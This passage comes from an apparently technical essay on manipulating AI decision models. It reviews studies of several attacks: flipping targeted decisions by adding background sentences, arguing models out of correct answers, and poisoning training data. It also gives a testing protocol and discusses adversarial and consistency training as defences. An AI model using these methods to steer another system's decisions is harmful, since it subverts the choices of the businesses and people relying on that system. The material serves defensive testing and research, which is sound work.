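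or 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the fall. If the company tested the model on a fresh sample of 1,000 cases before and after the attack, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. The attack would have to add around 20 errors before the fall reached twice that amount.

Running both tests on the same cases makes the flips much easier to find, provided someone compares the decisions one by one. Accuracy alone may not reveal them. If the altered model also corrects three old mistakes, accuracy stays at exactly 95%. And if the contracts the adversary cares about aren't in the test set, the test can't detect flips in those decisions. Even three errors in 1,000 can matter, because an adversary who can choose them will choose the largest contracts.

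### Equally accurate models that disagree

Specific decisions can also change when a company replaces one model with another that is just as accurate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls it "predictive multiplicity" when models with nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions about individual cases.

Their smallest example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features. Each of the four combinations occurs 25 times, and the right answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most 75 cases right. Four classifiers reach 75, and each is wrong about a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and on every case one of the four gives a different answer from the other three.

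To measure this in real data, they take the most accurate model h₀ and all competing models whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor disagrees with h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor disagrees with it. Accuracy puts a limit on discrepancy. With two possible answers, one of them right, two models can disagree about a case only if exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreements therefore can't outnumber the two models' errors added together:

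$$\text{discrepancy} \le R + (R + \varepsilon) = 2R + \varepsilon$$

where R is the error rate of h₀. In the small example, R is 25% and the discrepancy is 50%, the highest possible. Two supplier models with 95% accuracy could disagree on up to 100 of 1,000 choices.

Marx and colleagues examined records from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They compared the best linear model with others whose error rates were at most one percentage point higher. One of these competitors disagreed with the best model on 17% of predictions, and 44% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one competitor. For one person whom the best model predicted would be rearrested, they found a model that predicted the opposite and had the same training and test error rates, to the nearest tenth of a percentage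 point. The two models disagreed on 0.0% of the test set. A vendor choosing between them could have decided that person's outcome without changing the reported error rates.

Conflicting predictions can affect some groups more than others. In a related dataset on violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. A less thorough search can also understate how common these conflicts are. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard method, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%.

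The best models on these datasets were wrong about a third of the time, so models could disagree on many cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, in medical decisions, multiplicity falls when larger models improve accuracy. That fits the limit above, which restricts the number of disagreements but doesn't determine which people they affect.

Predictive multiplicity differs from a close call because one of the conflicting predictions must be wrong. Two models with acceptable average accuracy may disagree about whether a person will be rearrested, and nobody may be able to tell at the time which one is wrong.

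### Flipping a chosen decision through the training data

An adversary who can alter the training data doesn't have to wait for a convenient alternative model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to produce one that changes its answer on a chosen case. An influence function estimates how a small change to one training example z would alter the trained model's loss on a test example. The loss, L, measures how badly the model does on an example. For a change to the input of z, the estimate per unit of change is

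$$-\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The rightmost term is the change in a training example's pull on the model's parameters θ when its input x changes. H describes how strongly the full training set holds the parameters in place, so its inverse converts this change in pull into a movement of the parameters. The first term converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

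Koh and Liang tested the attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish. They had trained its final layer on 1,800 images, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they took a training image and adjusted its pixels in the direction that would most increase the loss on that test image. They kept the adjustments so small that the image still looked the same, retrained the final layer and repeated the process up to 100 times. Altering one training image flipped the network's classification of 57% of the 591 test images. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

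These figures come from 591 separate attacks, each with its own altered training set, so they don't mean that one altered image made most of the model's answers wrong. If an attack flipped only its target, accuracy would fall from 98.5% to 98.3%. But in another test, altering a single training image flipped the model's answers on 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog. That training image contained both a dog and a fish, and it was the one the model was least confident about. Attacks on ambiguous training examples worked well because the model fitted those examples poorly, which gave them a large influence on its parameters. If the supplier model's training data contains many close calls, attackers might be able to exploit them in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

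The attack needs far more access than the ability to write one field in a supplier file. Koh and Liang used the network's gradients and retrained the network repeatedly, and they expected the attack to become harder with more training data. The altered images looked unchanged to a person, but their features inside the network shifted by about the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, so a defender who checks those features could detect the change.

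### Harm from flips between acceptable answers

When a single close-call decision flips, the company suffers little harm. It has said that it would accept either supplier, and an honest process would also have given many of the contracts to B. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes the related point that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable or even useful, because an applicant whom one company rejects arbitrarily can succeed at another.

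But small losses can add up. The company in the example lost only 0.1% because it compared each supplier with the best one available. If it had compared each new supplier with the current one and accepted anything up to 2% worse, ten successive replacements, each acceptable by that rule, could have left it with a supplier worth 18% less.

The decision also affects people other than the buyer. Supplier A lost 50 contracts, which matters to its employees even though the buyer was nearly indifferent. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity*, arbitrariness is a serious concern when people don't have equivalent opportunities elsewhere. Losing one close decision matters little if A can sell to other companies, but A may have no other buyers if those companies use the same decision model and the same trick works on all of them.

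The direction of the flips also matters. Tossing a coin in each close call would be arbitrary, but A and B would both win some of them. An adversary can make every close call go to B, which a fair coin would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The policy is then no longer neutral between the suppliers, and the company never agreed to that. But each decision is still acceptable by itself, because the company agreed to accept either supplier in a close call, so only someone who looks at many decisions together could notice the bias.

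### The cost of a finer standard

The company could try to eliminate close calls by grading more precisely. If A is worth 100 and B is worth 98, the company could count every choice of B as an error, and the adversary's 50 flips would then show up in the accuracy figure. This works when the difference is easy to measure, as when identical goods have different fixed prices.

Finding out which option is better is often expensive. Suppose supplier A is worth 2 more than supplier B, and each assessment of a supplier's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. Comparing one assessment of A with one of B would rank B higher about 39% of the time. Ranking A first 95% of the time would require averaging 34 assessments of each supplier. Always picking A instead of tossing a coin gains the company an average of 1 per choice, which is unlikely to pay for 68 assessments.

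Using a language model instead of human assessors costs less, but the ratings are still noisy. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers had language models rate each response ten times. At least one in five ratings differed from the most common rating for that response, and responses often tied. Forcing such a judge to break ties could give close calls confident labels that have little basis.

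Some decisions would remain close calls even with perfect measurement. In a clinical dilemma, making the standard finer would require deciding how much respecting the patient's wishes matters compared with avoiding harm, which is a choice about values. Someone needs the right to make that choice, and hiding it in a scoring formula doesn't remove the disagreement.

A secondary criterion may not narrow the choice to one model either. Marx and colleagues tried choosing among their competing models by how similar each model's accuracy was across ethnic groups, but 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that criterion too. They support using secondary criteria that reflect real goals, but not adding one merely to break a tie.

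A precise rule also gives adversaries a new target. If the company always gives close calls to the supplier with the lower estimated cost, the founding year and the listing order no longer matter, which is an improvement. But the choice between two nearly identical bids now depends on a few euros in a cost estimate. B's agent can lower B's estimate by that much, and the grader will then mark B as the only correct choice.

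## Testing how easily an outsider can flip decisions

A company can find out how exposed its decisions are by attacking them itself. The flip rate it gets will depend on the rules of the test as well as on the model, so it should settle the rules before the first attempt. For the supplier model, they might look like this:

1. **Fix the decisions.** Take 200 past files for which the purchasing staff agree that A is the right choice, and keep the ones the model gets right, say 160.
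2. **State what the outsider may change and see.** B's agent may add up to two sentences to the comments field and sees only which supplier wins.
3. **Fix the target option.** Here it is B. With more than two options, flips to a chosen option measure control over the decision, whereas counting any wrong answer measures only an error rate, a distinction that *JevBreak* treats as central.
4. **Limit the attempts.** The agent gets 20 per file, and a file that survives all 20 still counts in the total.
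5. **Have people check the additions.** Staff who don't know which comments worked judge whether A is still the right choice.
6. **Run a neutral control.** Another writer, who doesn't know which supplier is supposed to win, gets the same number of attempts.

Suppose the agent's comments flip 40 of the 160 decisions, and the staff find that four of those comments made B the better choice. Excluding those leaves 36 flips, or 22.5%. If neutral comments flip eight decisions, or 5%, aiming the comments at B adds 17.5 percentage points to the flip rate.

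Some flips may come from the model's own randomness, so a test needs a retest baseline. If the model picked B by chance in 1% of runs on an unchanged file, trying 20 comments that had no effect would still produce at least one "flip" in about 18% of files. The neutral control would also show these chance flips, and rerunning each successful comment several times would rule out most of them.

If the agent flips nothing in 160 files, its true flip rate could still be about 2%, and a more skilled agent might flip more. The rules above are for flips that cause errors. For close calls, the company would record which acceptable supplier wins. A company that plans to train the model on the flips it finds should first set some files aside, so that it can test the trained model on files it hasn't seen.

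### A test of four decision systems

Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four systems. The first was Jev, and the second was OpenSourceJev, an open imitation of Jev built on a Qwen language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The third used the same Qwen weights but scored numbered options directly, and the fourth was Von, a decision model with 395 million parameters. The researchers took 100 test items from each of seven datasets. Two datasets cover academic knowledge, two cover stories and social situations, and one covers arguments in European human-rights cases. Another has questions with several right answers, and in the last, an assistant must choose which software tool to use next.

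The test used only decisions that each system initially got right, between 285 and 508 per system. For each decision, the target was the wrong option that the system had given the highest probability. Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter language model, proposed background sentences to add, while the original text, question and options stayed the same. A separate run of Gemma, which wasn't given the target, rejected additions that fitted badly, changed the right answer or included instructions on what to select. Only accepted additions went to the system and counted as attempts.

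The search tried to raise the target's margin m above zero. Each decision got up to four rounds of 16 proposals, so there were at most 64 attempts. In the first round every proposal started from the original input. In later rounds four did so, and the other twelve each added a sentence to an earlier version. The search chose version j with probability

$$\pi_j = 0.9\,\frac{e^{m_j}}{\sum_k e^{m_k}} + \frac{0.1}{N}$$

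where N is the number of versions so far, including the original. Versions close to a flip therefore got most of the new attempts, and the second term gave every other version a small chance.

The climate-ethics question described earlier shows why the margin is useful. Jev initially gave the right option a probability of 0.97 and the target 0.01, a margin of −4.57. One addition raised the target's probability to 0.09 without flipping the decision. Its margin was −2.30, so its weight in the first term was almost ten times the original's. Another addition made Jev more certain of the right option, and a later one flipped the decision.

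The main result is the targeted flip rate within K attempts:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(K) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\; \max_{z \in E_K(u)} I_u(z)$$

U is the set of decisions the system initially got right, E_K(u) is the set of additions tried on decision u in the first K attempts, and I is 1 if the system selected the target and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a decision counts as flipped if at least one of the K attempts succeeds.

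| System | Decisions tested | One neutral sentence | One sentence, target known | Search, up to 64 attempts | Search, decisions initially at least 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Von | 328 | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% | 59.7% |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 285 | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% | 59.3% |

On Jev, a single added sentence flipped 2.2% of decisions, or 16.9% when the writer was told which option to favour. A search that makes repeated attempts and learns from them raised this to 61.4%. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the search, Xu and colleagues also gave the writer up to 64 attempts without feedback, each adding one sentence to the original input, and 48.0% of decisions flipped. Repetition therefore accounts for about 31 points of the 44.5-point rise, and the search for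 the other 13.4. Part of the search's advantage may come from adding more text, because it could combine up to four sentences, and only 41.5% of decisions flipped with a single sentence during the search.

The experiment has no control in which a neutral writer gets 64 attempts, so 2.2% is not the right baseline for 61.4%. The missing figure is hard to guess because some decisions evidently flip easily and others hardly at all. If every informed attempt had a 16.9% chance of flipping every decision, 64 attempts would flip nearly all of them, but they flipped only 48%.

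The flip rate also depends on how many attempts the search makes, so it is hard to interpret without that number. On Jev, the search had flipped 40.4% of decisions after 16 attempts and 51.4% after 32, and it was still flipping more when it ended.

Chance can't explain most of these flips. Xu and colleagues took 100 of Jev's 312 flipped decisions and ran the original and altered inputs ten more times each. In 97 cases, Jev chose the target at least eight times with the altered input, and in 94 of those it also gave the right answer at least eight times with the original.

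### Confident decisions and attackers who see less

Jev's decisions were harder to flip when it was initially confident. The search flipped 87.6% of decisions in which Jev had initially given the right option a probability below 0.7, compared with 45.5% where the probability was at least 0.9. In more than a third of the decisions that started at 0.9 or above, Jev ended up giving the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. Software that sends only uncertain decisions to a person could miss these flips.

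The earlier supplier calculation assumed that remarks shift the score by small random amounts, which almost never overcome a margin of 1.0. A probability of 0.9 implies a margin of at least 2.2. An attacker who writes remarks for a particular target and keeps the ones that work can evidently shift the score much further than random remarks would.

Hiding the probabilities from the attacker would have prevented only about one in nine flips in a test by Xu and colleagues. They ran the search on 140 of Jev's decisions, 20 from each dataset. It flipped 63.6% when it could use the margin to choose which additions to extend, and 56.4% when it knew only whether the target had won. The difference of 7.1 points has a 95% interval from 2.1 to 12.9, so the probabilities did help the attacker. The test may understate the protection a little, because even the restricted search used probabilities to target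 the most probable wrong option and to stop once that option's probability was high enough.

An attacker may be able to flip a system's decisions without querying it. The researchers took the best addition found for each decision on one system and tried it unchanged on the others, including when the search had failed to flip that decision on the first system. Transferring additions between the two systems that share Qwen's weights flipped 44.2% of decisions in one direction and 47.8% in the other. For the other pairs, the rate ranged from 21.1% to 31.2%. Additions developed on OpenSourceJev flipped 25.2% of Jev's decisions, but 47 of those 69 flips came from the multiple-answer and tool-choice datasets. On the other five datasets, the rate was 16%. An attacker's chances with a closed system may therefore depend heavily on the kind of decision.

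### Did the right answer stay the same?

Three people judged 250 successful additions from the four systems, mixed with 100 that had passed the automatic check but hadn't caused a flip. They didn't know the target or the outcome. For 91.6% of the successful additions, a majority agreed that the text was natural, that the right answer hadn't changed and that it added no decisive new evidence. The same was true of 93.0% of the unsuccessful additions, so the flips weren't mainly caused by bad additions that the automatic check had missed. If the 91.6% rate held for Jev alone, counting only the additions that passed the human check would lower its flip rate from 61.4% to about 56%.

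Wang and colleagues got a much less favourable result with their own check. They ran both attacks on the same inputs from MuSR, a dataset of reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries. Of the 44 flips from their own attack, 40 passed the check, compared with 2 of the 40 from Xu and colleagues' attack. They attribute the difference to whether an attack leaves the facts of the case unchanged.

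Xu and colleagues' rules allowed new facts as long as the right answer didn't change. In a murder mystery, a new detail about an innocent suspect is evidence, even if it isn't enough to change the verdict. A flip caused by such a detail could pass a check that the right answer is the same but fail a check that the facts are the same. This difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap, so it would help to have the same people judge the same flips under both rules.

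The right rule for a company depends on what an outsider can do. Xu and colleagues' test is closer to the threat if B's agent can put invented details into the file as established facts, while Wang and colleagues' is closer if the agent can only add comments labelled as an outsider's. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, the attack flipped 34.7% of 216 correct decisions by Jev, or 30.1% after the check, and a success took 14.3 queries on average. It flipped between 47% and 67% of correct decisions by five other models. The two groups used different sets of decisions, so the difference between Jev's 30% in this test and 61% in Xu and colleagues' doesn't measure the effect of the stricter rule.

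### What the four-system test leaves open

The three open systems are small, and the paper gives no size for Jev. Some of the initially correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Von got 16 of 100 questions right on one of the two knowledge datasets, and the search flipped all 16. The rates for Jev are more informative, because it got 83 of 100 right on the other knowledge dataset and the search still flipped 45.8% of those.

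The test was also easier because it targeted the most probable wrong option, which is usually the easiest to reach. A real adversary wants a particular outcome, which may be the fifth most probable. This makes no difference with two suppliers, but with ten, a test should target the options that someone would profit from.

Flip rates also varied between tasks. On Jev they ranged from 40.0% for legal arguments to 85.7% for choosing a software tool, so a company can't use the average to estimate the rate for its own decisions. All the tasks were in English and had known answers, and each decision stood alone. If an agent picks the wrong tool, that choice changes what it sees next, but Xu and colleagues didn't track those consequences. They also didn't test a defence.

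### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

An outsider who can't hide a detail in the background may be able to argue openly for the wrong option. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how often this works on seven language models. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. First, they instructed a model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, a model answered the question, and if it was right, it saw the argument and answered again. The flip rate is

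$$\mathrm{AFR} = \Pr\big[\,\text{final answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right, an argument exists}\,\big]$$

The second condition is included because models could refuse to write an argument. When each model read anonymous arguments it had written itself, flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers.

The argument's length made little difference on average. The mean flip rate was 48.4% with one sentence and 50.2% with ten, although two of the smaller Qwen models flipped about 10 points more often with the longer arguments. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session increased the flip rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. An outsider who can fake the source of a comment may therefore be able to flip more decisions than one who can only choose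 its words.

When the researchers swapped ten-sentence arguments between models, the model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%. A model's willingness to write wrong arguments was a poor guide to how well it resisted them. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41.3% of the arguments, more than any other model, but flipped most often when given such arguments.

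The average flip rate also varied widely by subject, from 20.9% for elementary mathematics to 80.8% for moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that it is easier to argue plausibly for a wrong answer when the question calls for interpretation than when someone can calculate the answer. If so, supplier choices that rest on judgement are probably easier to attack than those that rest on a price comparison.

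The experiment lacks the neutral control described in the protocol above. The prompt told the model that the reasoning supported another choice, and the researchers never had the model answer again after irrelevant text or no text, so some of the flips may have happened simply because the model was challenged. The researchers also counted a change to any wrong option as a flip, so the figures measure how unstable the answers were, not how well an outsider could steer the model to a chosen answer.

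A stronger set of arguments, MaxFlip, uses the argument for each question that had flipped the most models. It raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose the most, from 45.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-5.1's rise from 21.3% to 23.6% was not statistically significant. The same seven models were used to pick and test the arguments, so the rise might be smaller for other models.

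In Nikeghbal and colleagues' test, the flip rate within the Qwen family fell from 64.3% with 4 billion parameters to 39.3% with 9 billion and 17.5% with 35 billion. Larger decision models might likewise resist background details better than the small ones Xu and colleagues tested. Size isn't a reliable guide across families, though, since Llama-3.3-70B flipped 75.8% of the time. Nikeghbal and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and letting a model think before answering could raise or lower the rates.

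### What a list of cruxes would add

None of these attackers had a list of the model's cruxes. In Xu and colleagues' search, the writer knew the case, the right answer and the target, but had to guess which details would sway the system. A list might replace some of that guesswork.

The closest direct measurements come from older classifiers and use importance scores instead of cruxes. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) studied seven malware detectors and one classifier of handwritten digits. In ordinary attacks on these models, an average of 36% of the feature changes pushed towards the correct answer, even when the attack as a whole succeeded. Amich and Eshete then used explanation tools to find the features that supported the correct answer and changed only those. Accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 points on average, and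 four of the eight models got every altered case wrong.

That is a sizeable gain, but a supplier file is a very different target. Those four models used yes-or-no features, so reversing a feature once removed its support for the right answer. The researchers changed the features directly, without having to build working malware that had them. Generating the explanations also takes many queries, because the tools they used, LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered copies of each input.

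Research on text classifiers suggests that attackers need fewer queries when they know more about which words matter. A common attack ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces them in that order until the label changes, so a poor ranking wastes queries. *Explain2Attack* (2020) describes how to learn the ranking without querying the target for it. *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021) describes a version that also learns from the target's predictions. This reduced the average number of queries in most experiments on sentiment classifiers and improved the attack's performance in three out of four.

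Xu and colleagues' data also give mixed evidence on whether information about the target helps the writer. They trained the writer on additions that had worked on Jev in other cases, then let it write one complete addition for each new case. The flip rate rose from 16.1% to 21.9%, so knowledge of what sways a system can carry over to new decisions. But showing the writer how earlier additions had moved the probabilities didn't help. It flipped 61.4% of the 140 decisions with those numbers, compared with 63.6% when only the search used them, so a writer may not be able to use accurate information about the target.

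No published study appears to have given an attacker a list of extracted cruxes and measured the gain over an attacker without one. The experiment would be fairly simple. The same attacker would work on the same decisions, with the same limit on attempts and the same human check, under four conditions:

| What the attacker receives | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| The case and the target only | How well the attacker does without help |
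| The same, plus the target model's cruxes | The total effect of the list |
| The same, plus equally specific details that aren't cruxes | Whether any list of details would help as much |
| The same, plus another model's cruxes | Whether an attacker needs access to the target to make the list |

The test would have to use cruxes that flip the decision when someone edits them. Reber and colleagues find cruxes by looking for disagreements between rollouts, but these are only candidates. If editing most of them doesn't flip the decision, knowing the cruxes could look useless even if it isn't. About 500 decisions should be enough to detect a moderate gain. With 508, Xu and colleagues measured the trained writer's improvement as 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.1.

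The result should include the flip rate after different numbers of attempts. Suppose B's agent could write about ten topics, and only a remark about the audit would flip the decision. The agent would need 5.5 attempts on average if it tried topics in random order, but only one if it had the list. With a limit of three attempts, the list would raise its chance of success from 30% to 100%. With a limit of ten or more, it would always succeed, even without the list. The list could therefore help a lot when each attempt is risky or takes a lot of resources, but not at all when the attacker can freely keep trying. Any queries the attacker uses to build the list should count towards the limit, but a leaked list requires none.

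The experiment should also report legitimate and spurious cruxes separately. An attacker who has to leave the right answer unchanged can't reverse a legitimate crux such as the audit result, and can only try to change how much weight the model gives it. A spurious crux such as the founding year is easier to exploit, because the attacker can just mention it. If only spurious cruxes helped attackers, a company could show its reviewers the legitimate ones without much worry about leaks, but if both kinds helped, it would have to guard the whole list.

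## What adversarial training fixes and what it leaves

Once a company knows which inputs flip its model's decisions, it can train the model on them. In adversarial training, a search looks for inputs that make the model fail, and training then corrects the model on those inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single objective:

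$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its right answer, θ the model's parameters and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L measures how badly the model does on an example. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer part searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss after those changes. Because y stays fixed, the objective only makes sense if no change in S alters the right answer.

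Suppose the purchasing staff agree that A is the only right choice in the original supplier file, and let the loss be minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The model gives A a probability of 0.60, so the loss is 0.51. In one training round, the search tries harmless remarks and finds that the sentence about A's founding year raises the loss most, to 0.74, by lowering the score from 0.4 to −0.1. The training program then computes the gradient on the altered file, with A still as the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. When it returns to this file in a later round, it searches again, because a different remark may now raise the loss most.

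For images, Mądry and colleagues searched with the gradient. They started from a small random change, then repeatedly moved every pixel a short step in the direction that raised the loss and pulled back any pixel that had moved too far. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack. A network with ordinary training scored 6.4% under a much weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 45.8% under the strongest attack. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

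The protection depends on both the search and the set S. Networks trained against large changes found by a one-step search had no resistance to the repeated search. The MNIST network also did much worse when the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. Likewise, if the supplier model trains only on remarks about A, it may remain vulnerable to remarks about B.

### Using cruxes as training examples

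Crux finding can supply the examples for adversarial training:

1. Find a crux and confirm it by editing the input.
2. Have someone decide whether it is legitimate or spurious.
3. If it is spurious, write files in which it changes and the right answer stays the same.
4. Train the model on the original and altered files.
5. Search the trained model again, using files that the training left out.

If the founding-year sentence appears only in altered files that A should win, the model could learn to treat it as a sign for A, and A's agent could then exploit that. The sentence should therefore also appear in altered files that B should win.

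Training can also stop a flip without removing the crux. Suppose the supplier model has a weight of −0.5 for the founding-year sentence. The table shows the effect of training the model on the altered file for one gradient step of size 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Weight of lower cost | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Weight of June delivery | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Weight of clean audit | 0.30 | 0.35 |
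| Weight of founding-year sentence | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Score of the altered file | −0.10 | 0.16 |

A wins again, but the sentence still lowers its score by 0.45. Most of the improvement came from changes to other weights, including the delivery weight, which had nothing to do with the problem. Another harmless remark that lowered A's score by 0.2 would flip the decision back to B. Further training on balanced files should shrink the sentence's weight, but the company can't tell how far it has shrunk just by checking that the old attack no longer works.

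### Errors, close calls and hidden errors

When a flip causes an error, the loss rises and the gradient pushes the model back towards the right answer. Adversarial training suits this case, as long as the search finds the flip and the label is right.

A flip between two acceptable answers is different. If the company counts any acceptable answer as correct, the natural loss is

$$L = -\ln \sum_{o \in \mathcal{A}(x)} p(o)$$

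where 𝒜(x) is the set of acceptable answers and p(o) is the probability that the model gives to option o. If A and B are the only suppliers and both are acceptable, their probabilities always add up to 1 and the loss is always 0. The gradient is 0 as well, so the training has no effect on which of them wins. B's agent could flip every close call without producing anything for the training to correct.

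Adding an unacceptable supplier C doesn't help. If C has a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11 no matter how A and B split the remaining 0.9. The gradient lowers C's score and raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities. If anything, this slightly widens the lead of whichever of A and B is already ahead.

The company could create a gradient by labelling A as the only right answer. Reversing the audit finding would then raise the loss from 0.51 to 0.80, and training would push the model towards A even with a failed audit. But nothing in the company's standard favours A in a close call, so the model would learn an arbitrary preference. It might also apply that preference to files in which a failed audit should rule A out.

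Errors that hardly affect accuracy add so little to the average loss that they are easy to miss. If the founding-year sentence flips three of 1,000 decisions and raises the loss by 0.23 in each, the average loss rises by only 0.0007. Adversarial training helps because it searches for such cases and repeats them during training. But retraining can change other decisions without changing accuracy, so the company should compare the model's decisions on unaltered files before and after training. Training against altered inputs also isn't designed to undo tampering with the training data, such as Koh and Liang's attack.

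### Training for consistency

Consistency training doesn't need to know the right answer. It shows the model two versions of an input that should be treated alike, and penalizes any difference between the outputs. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty, the loss for a clean file x and an altered file x′ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x)\;\big\|\;p(\cdot \mid x')\,\big]$$

The founding-year sentence lowers the model's probability of choosing supplier A from 0.60 to 0.475, which gives a penalty of 0.031 nats. The penalty applies even if both suppliers are acceptable, so consistency training can work on close calls. The model learns to make the same choice with and without the sentence, and nobody has to decide which supplier is better.

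The penalty measures how far the probabilities move, not whether the decision flips. A remark that moves A from 0.505 to 0.495 flips the decision but incurs a penalty of only 0.0002, while one that moves A from 0.90 to 0.75 incurs a penalty of 0.07 even though A still wins. The training therefore puts the least pressure on the closest decisions, which even a small remaining effect can flip. A company worried about close calls could give them extra weight or penalize changes in the margin.

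*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of consistency training on language models. The targets were sycophancy, where a model adopts the user's mistaken opinion, and jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In output training, the model first answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the user's opinion or the jailbreak text. In activation training, the model learns to produce nearly the same internal activations for the words that the two prompts share at the end.

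Irpan and colleagues trained the model on its own answers, so they didn't need a separate set of ideal responses. But the method depends on the clean answer being good. If the model already makes the wrong choice when given the clean supplier file, consistency training makes it repeat that choice more reliably. The researchers therefore kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request.

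### Learning to ignore too much

Consistency training also assumes that the model should treat the two versions alike. Reversing the audit moves A's probability from 0.60 to 0.45, and the penalty, computed from the unrounded probabilities, is about 0.044 nats. This is larger than the penalty for the irrelevant founding-year sentence. But if A really failed its audit and the purchasing rules require a clean one, the decision should change. Penalizing that change would teach the model to ignore a legitimate crux.

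In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to an input semantic if it changes the true answer, as given by an oracle such as a human judge, and a nuisance if it doesn't. A model can fail by reacting to nuisance changes or by ignoring semantic ones.

They showed an extreme case of the second failure in image classifiers with ordinary training. They built a network that could run backwards, combined the values it used to classify one image with the remaining values from another, and turned the combination back into an image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

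Adversarial training can make this worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change within that limit could move it away from the correct digit. On 100 images edited by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's reading only 63% of the time. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The network disagreed with people because its guarantee, though valid, covered changes that altered the correct digit.

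Other defended networks had the same problem. On edits that changed people's answers, an undefended network matched the new answer 51% of the time, while five defended ones matched it between 8% and 27% of the time. Three of those defences were not designed for changes as large as the 0.4 limit. But even networks trained against changes well below 0.1 missed meaningful edits more often than the undefended network did.

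Measuring similarity by the size of a change causes the problem. In a supplier file, replacing "passed" with "failed" changes one word and reverses the audit, but the founding-year sentence may add a dozen words and should not affect the decision. If S contains every edit of up to twelve words, training will teach the model to ignore audits, but limiting S to edits too small to reverse a finding leaves out the founding-year sentence. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always ranks such changes correctly is as hard as building a model that always gives the right answer.

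A company can avoid relying on distance by listing the changes that shouldn't matter and training on those. It should also include files in which a legitimate crux changes and the answer changes with it. The model would learn that the audit matters from a file with a failed audit and the label B, and that the date doesn't from a file with the founding-year sentence and the label A. Tramèr and colleagues tried part of this by also training on digits that were slightly rotated or shifted, which doesn't change their meaning. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

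### Features that are useful but easy to change

A model may rely on a spurious crux because it helps. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as useful if it correlates with the right answer, and as robust if it still does after the attacker has made the worst allowed change. With the two possible answers written as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful and robust if, respectively,

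$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose good suppliers tended to have well-written comments in the company's past files. Writing quality would then help the model make better choices until B's agent hired a better writer.

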